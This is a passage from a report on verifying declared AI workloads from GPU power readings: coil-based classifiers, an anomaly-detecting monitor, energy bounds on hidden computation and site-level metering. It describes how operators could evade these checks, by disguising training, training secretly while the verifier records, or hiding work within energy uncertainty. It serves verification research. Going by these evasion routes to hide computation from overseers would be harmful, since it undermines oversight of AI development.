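Gargiulo and Kulp took their measurements outside the chip by clamping a Rogowski coil, which senses changes in a current without touching the wire, around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200. In a real inspection, the verifier would own the coil, and the readings would not pass through the host.

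The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 510 captured training and 170 captured inference, using 17 open language models, and the other 250 captured other programs or an idle GPU. A random forest separated the three classes with 97% accuracy when tested on models it had not learned from. Labeling everything as training would have been right 55% of the time. The coil took 10 million readings a second, but the useful patterns were mostly slower than 20,000 cycles a second. Cutting the readings to about 39,000 a second hardly affected the classifier.

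NVML gives nine signals once a second, while the coil gives one signal 10 million times a second. The optimizer update in the earlier training example lasts about 10 milliseconds, so a reading taken once a second would probably miss it or average it away. The coil would take 100,000 readings in that time, but it can't show how much memory is in use or how much data is going to the host. It also can't show average power, because it responds only to currents that vary at least about 34 times a second.

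The two classifiers are about equally accurate but were tested differently. Rahman and Tajdari used nine GPU models and only had to separate training from everything else, while Gargiulo and Kulp used a single GPU and three classes. A verifier might do best to use both kinds of reading, since an operator who falsified the slow counters would have to make them agree with the fast current measurements. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version of this comparison, using readings that had not been falsified, when they checked NVML's power figures against a smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer.

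In all of this work, detectors caught most of the training that researchers disguised, although some unfamiliar disguises sharply reduced detection.

A coil might reveal more than the operator wants. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers recovered a network's architecture and weights from physical side channels. Since the classifier worked nearly as well with far fewer readings, an agreement could specify a probe that takes readings less often, which would presumably reveal less.

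### Checking declared work against a recording

A classifier that recognizes training has to work on software it has never seen, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it will. Kimpson recorded a program that was new to Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on an H200, then ran two published versions of the classifier on the recordings. The version trained on ordinary work labeled 2.4% of prefill (the processing of users' prompts) as training. The version that had also learned from examples of disguised training labeled all of it as training, so a verifier relying on that version would have falsely accused an operator that was only processing prompts.

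Kimpson proposes checking instead whether the current looks like the work that the operator declared. The verifier first records the GPU's current during each kind of declared work, then trains a program called an isolation forest on the recordings. The program repeatedly splits the data at random, and a recording that ends up alone after only a few splits counts as unusual. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work, so that 95% of them scored below it. The monitor examines five-second windows of current, starting a new one every second, and raises an alarm when three out of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

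The method needs no examples of training. In Kimpson's main test, the declared work was inference with a small language model of 168 million weights, plus idle time. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of undeclared training, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. (An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the delay figure leaves these out.)

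The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes. It raised no alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, but that is too short a test to rule out a rate of up to 6.3 an hour. At that rate, a site with 1,000 GPUs would produce 6,300 false alarms every hour. The true rate could be far lower, but finding out would take much longer recordings of ordinary inference.

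An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. When the GPU ran scientific-style calculations that were not on the list of declared work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This is the right response if an agreement requires operators to declare everything, but the list could become long. Kimpson had to include prefill and decode separately, because the monitor flagged all prefill when trained only on other work. A company with many models and frequent software updates would often need new recordings. Recordings also have to span several days. When Kimpson trained the monitor on about four minutes of recordings from a single day, it flagged 29% of ordinary decode on other days.

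The method's main weakness is that the verifier has to make the recordings on the operator's hardware. If the recordings leave out some declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong. But some faults give no warning. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings the monitor learned from but included it in those used to set the threshold. Idle time then looked unusual, which pushed the threshold above the scores for training too. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. An operator could cause a similar failure by secretly training a model while the verifier was recording.

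Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and later test the monitor with known training. The working monitor flagged all of it, while the silent one flagged 0.17%. The test can still miss a fault if the known training looks less like the declared work than the hidden training does. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors check a warhead against a template and the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

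### How much hidden work a power reading leaves room for

Every calculation takes energy, so a verifier might hope to add up the energy a GPU used, subtract what the declared work needed, and find out whether anything is left over. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work such an audit could miss. They write the total energy over some period as

E = r·C + r′·C′ + E₀,

where C is the number of declared operations, C′ is the number of hidden ones, r and r′ are the energy per operation for each, and E₀ is overhead such as idle power. They assume that the verifier has a perfect meter and knows that the declared work really ran.

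The difficulty is that r isn't fixed. It depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the GPU's voltage. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain, so hidden work can use the difference between the highest and lowest plausible energy for the declared work:

C′ ≤ ((r_max − r_min)·C + ΔE₀) ÷ r′_min,

where ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

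Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on NVIDIA A100s. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations a second on two-byte numbers. If the declared work uses 42% of that capacity for one second, it performs 131 trillion operations. Each uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the declared work could use anywhere from 144 to 287 joules, a range of 143 joules. Overhead adds another 41 joules of uncertainty, for a total of 184. Hidden operations on one-byte numbers can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 joules could power about 361 trillion of them. They would also fit into the free time, because the A100 does one-byte operations twice as fast.

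In the worst case, where everything favors the cheater at once, the hidden work in this example is 1.16 times what the GPU can do in one second at the declared precision. In actual runs, Kimpson and colleagues did hidden work equal to 0.41 of the GPU's capacity without exceeding the energy limit. The real maximum on this hardware is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, so a total-energy reading alone rules out very little.

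The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier knows more:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Hidden work that could escape, as a share of the GPU's capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Only the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work takes, from running it again on the verifier's own hardware | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work resembles the language-model calculations in the study | 0.071 |
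| That the GPU is warmed up throughout | 0.059 |

The conditions in each row include those in the rows above it. The limit drops to 0.34 only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's GPU, because voltage changes with clock speed. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method a verifier could deploy today to read the clock speed, though they suggest an antenna near the rack might eventually do it.

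If even a 0.059 share of each GPU's capacity were hidden across 10,000 GPUs, the hidden work could equal the capacity of 590. The paper doesn't extend its limit to whole data centers, however, and the limit might be looser with a real meter. Kimpson and colleagues used the energy counter inside the A100, which they could trust in their own laboratory. A meter on the power supply would also count losses in the power equipment and the energy used for cooling, which would make the overhead less certain.

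The calculation uses only total energy, but a record of how power changes over time can still help identify the type of work, as the coil experiments show.

### Measuring a whole building

Fitting a coil to every GPU would be a large job. Each coil would also produce 35 GB of data a day at 200,000 two-byte readings a second, about the rate Kimpson used. A single meter where electricity enters the data center would be much simpler, but it would combine all the machines into one reading.

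Kimpson and colleagues studied this option in the simulations mentioned earlier, where they searched for the regular cycle of a training run. In practice, the cycle speeds up and slows down as GPUs overheat or wait for one another, so a search for a single fixed frequency can miss it. They used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path of the frequency over time. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run.

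This result depends on how realistic the simulation was. The training runs followed a published model of AI power use, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent one for inference. They also gave the main job 90% of the power available for AI work, so a training run that used a small part of a busy site would probably be harder to detect. The method detects a regular cycle, so other programs with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

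Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, could complement power measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the copied data with the declared work. The system described in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses taps as its main source of evidence and keeps the copied data on site, but still relies on guards and inspections to prevent tampering.

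### When the operator has to agree

The three approaches need the operator's consent at different times. With modified chips, the main decision comes before the operator starts using them. A government could require monitoring hardware as a condition of buying or exporting new accelerators, which would give it influence over operators that might later refuse an inspection, but the requirement would not cover chips that operators already own. Timed tasks need no new hardware, but the operator has to keep accepting them.

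Coils require the most physical access. Someone has to install them and make sure nobody moves them or changes the wiring. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need to be on site continuously. To check declared work against recordings, the verifier also needs the operator to cooperate while the recordings are being made.

A verifier could meter a site's electricity from outside the fence, with less reliance on the operator, but would need the electricity company's help. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which is visible to the utility but no larger than the load of many other facilities. To identify the site as an AI data center, the verifier would therefore need readings detailed enough to show how power use varies with the computing work. An operator can also generate its own power. If the site is in a rival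 country, the utility may answer to the same government that the verifier is trying to check.
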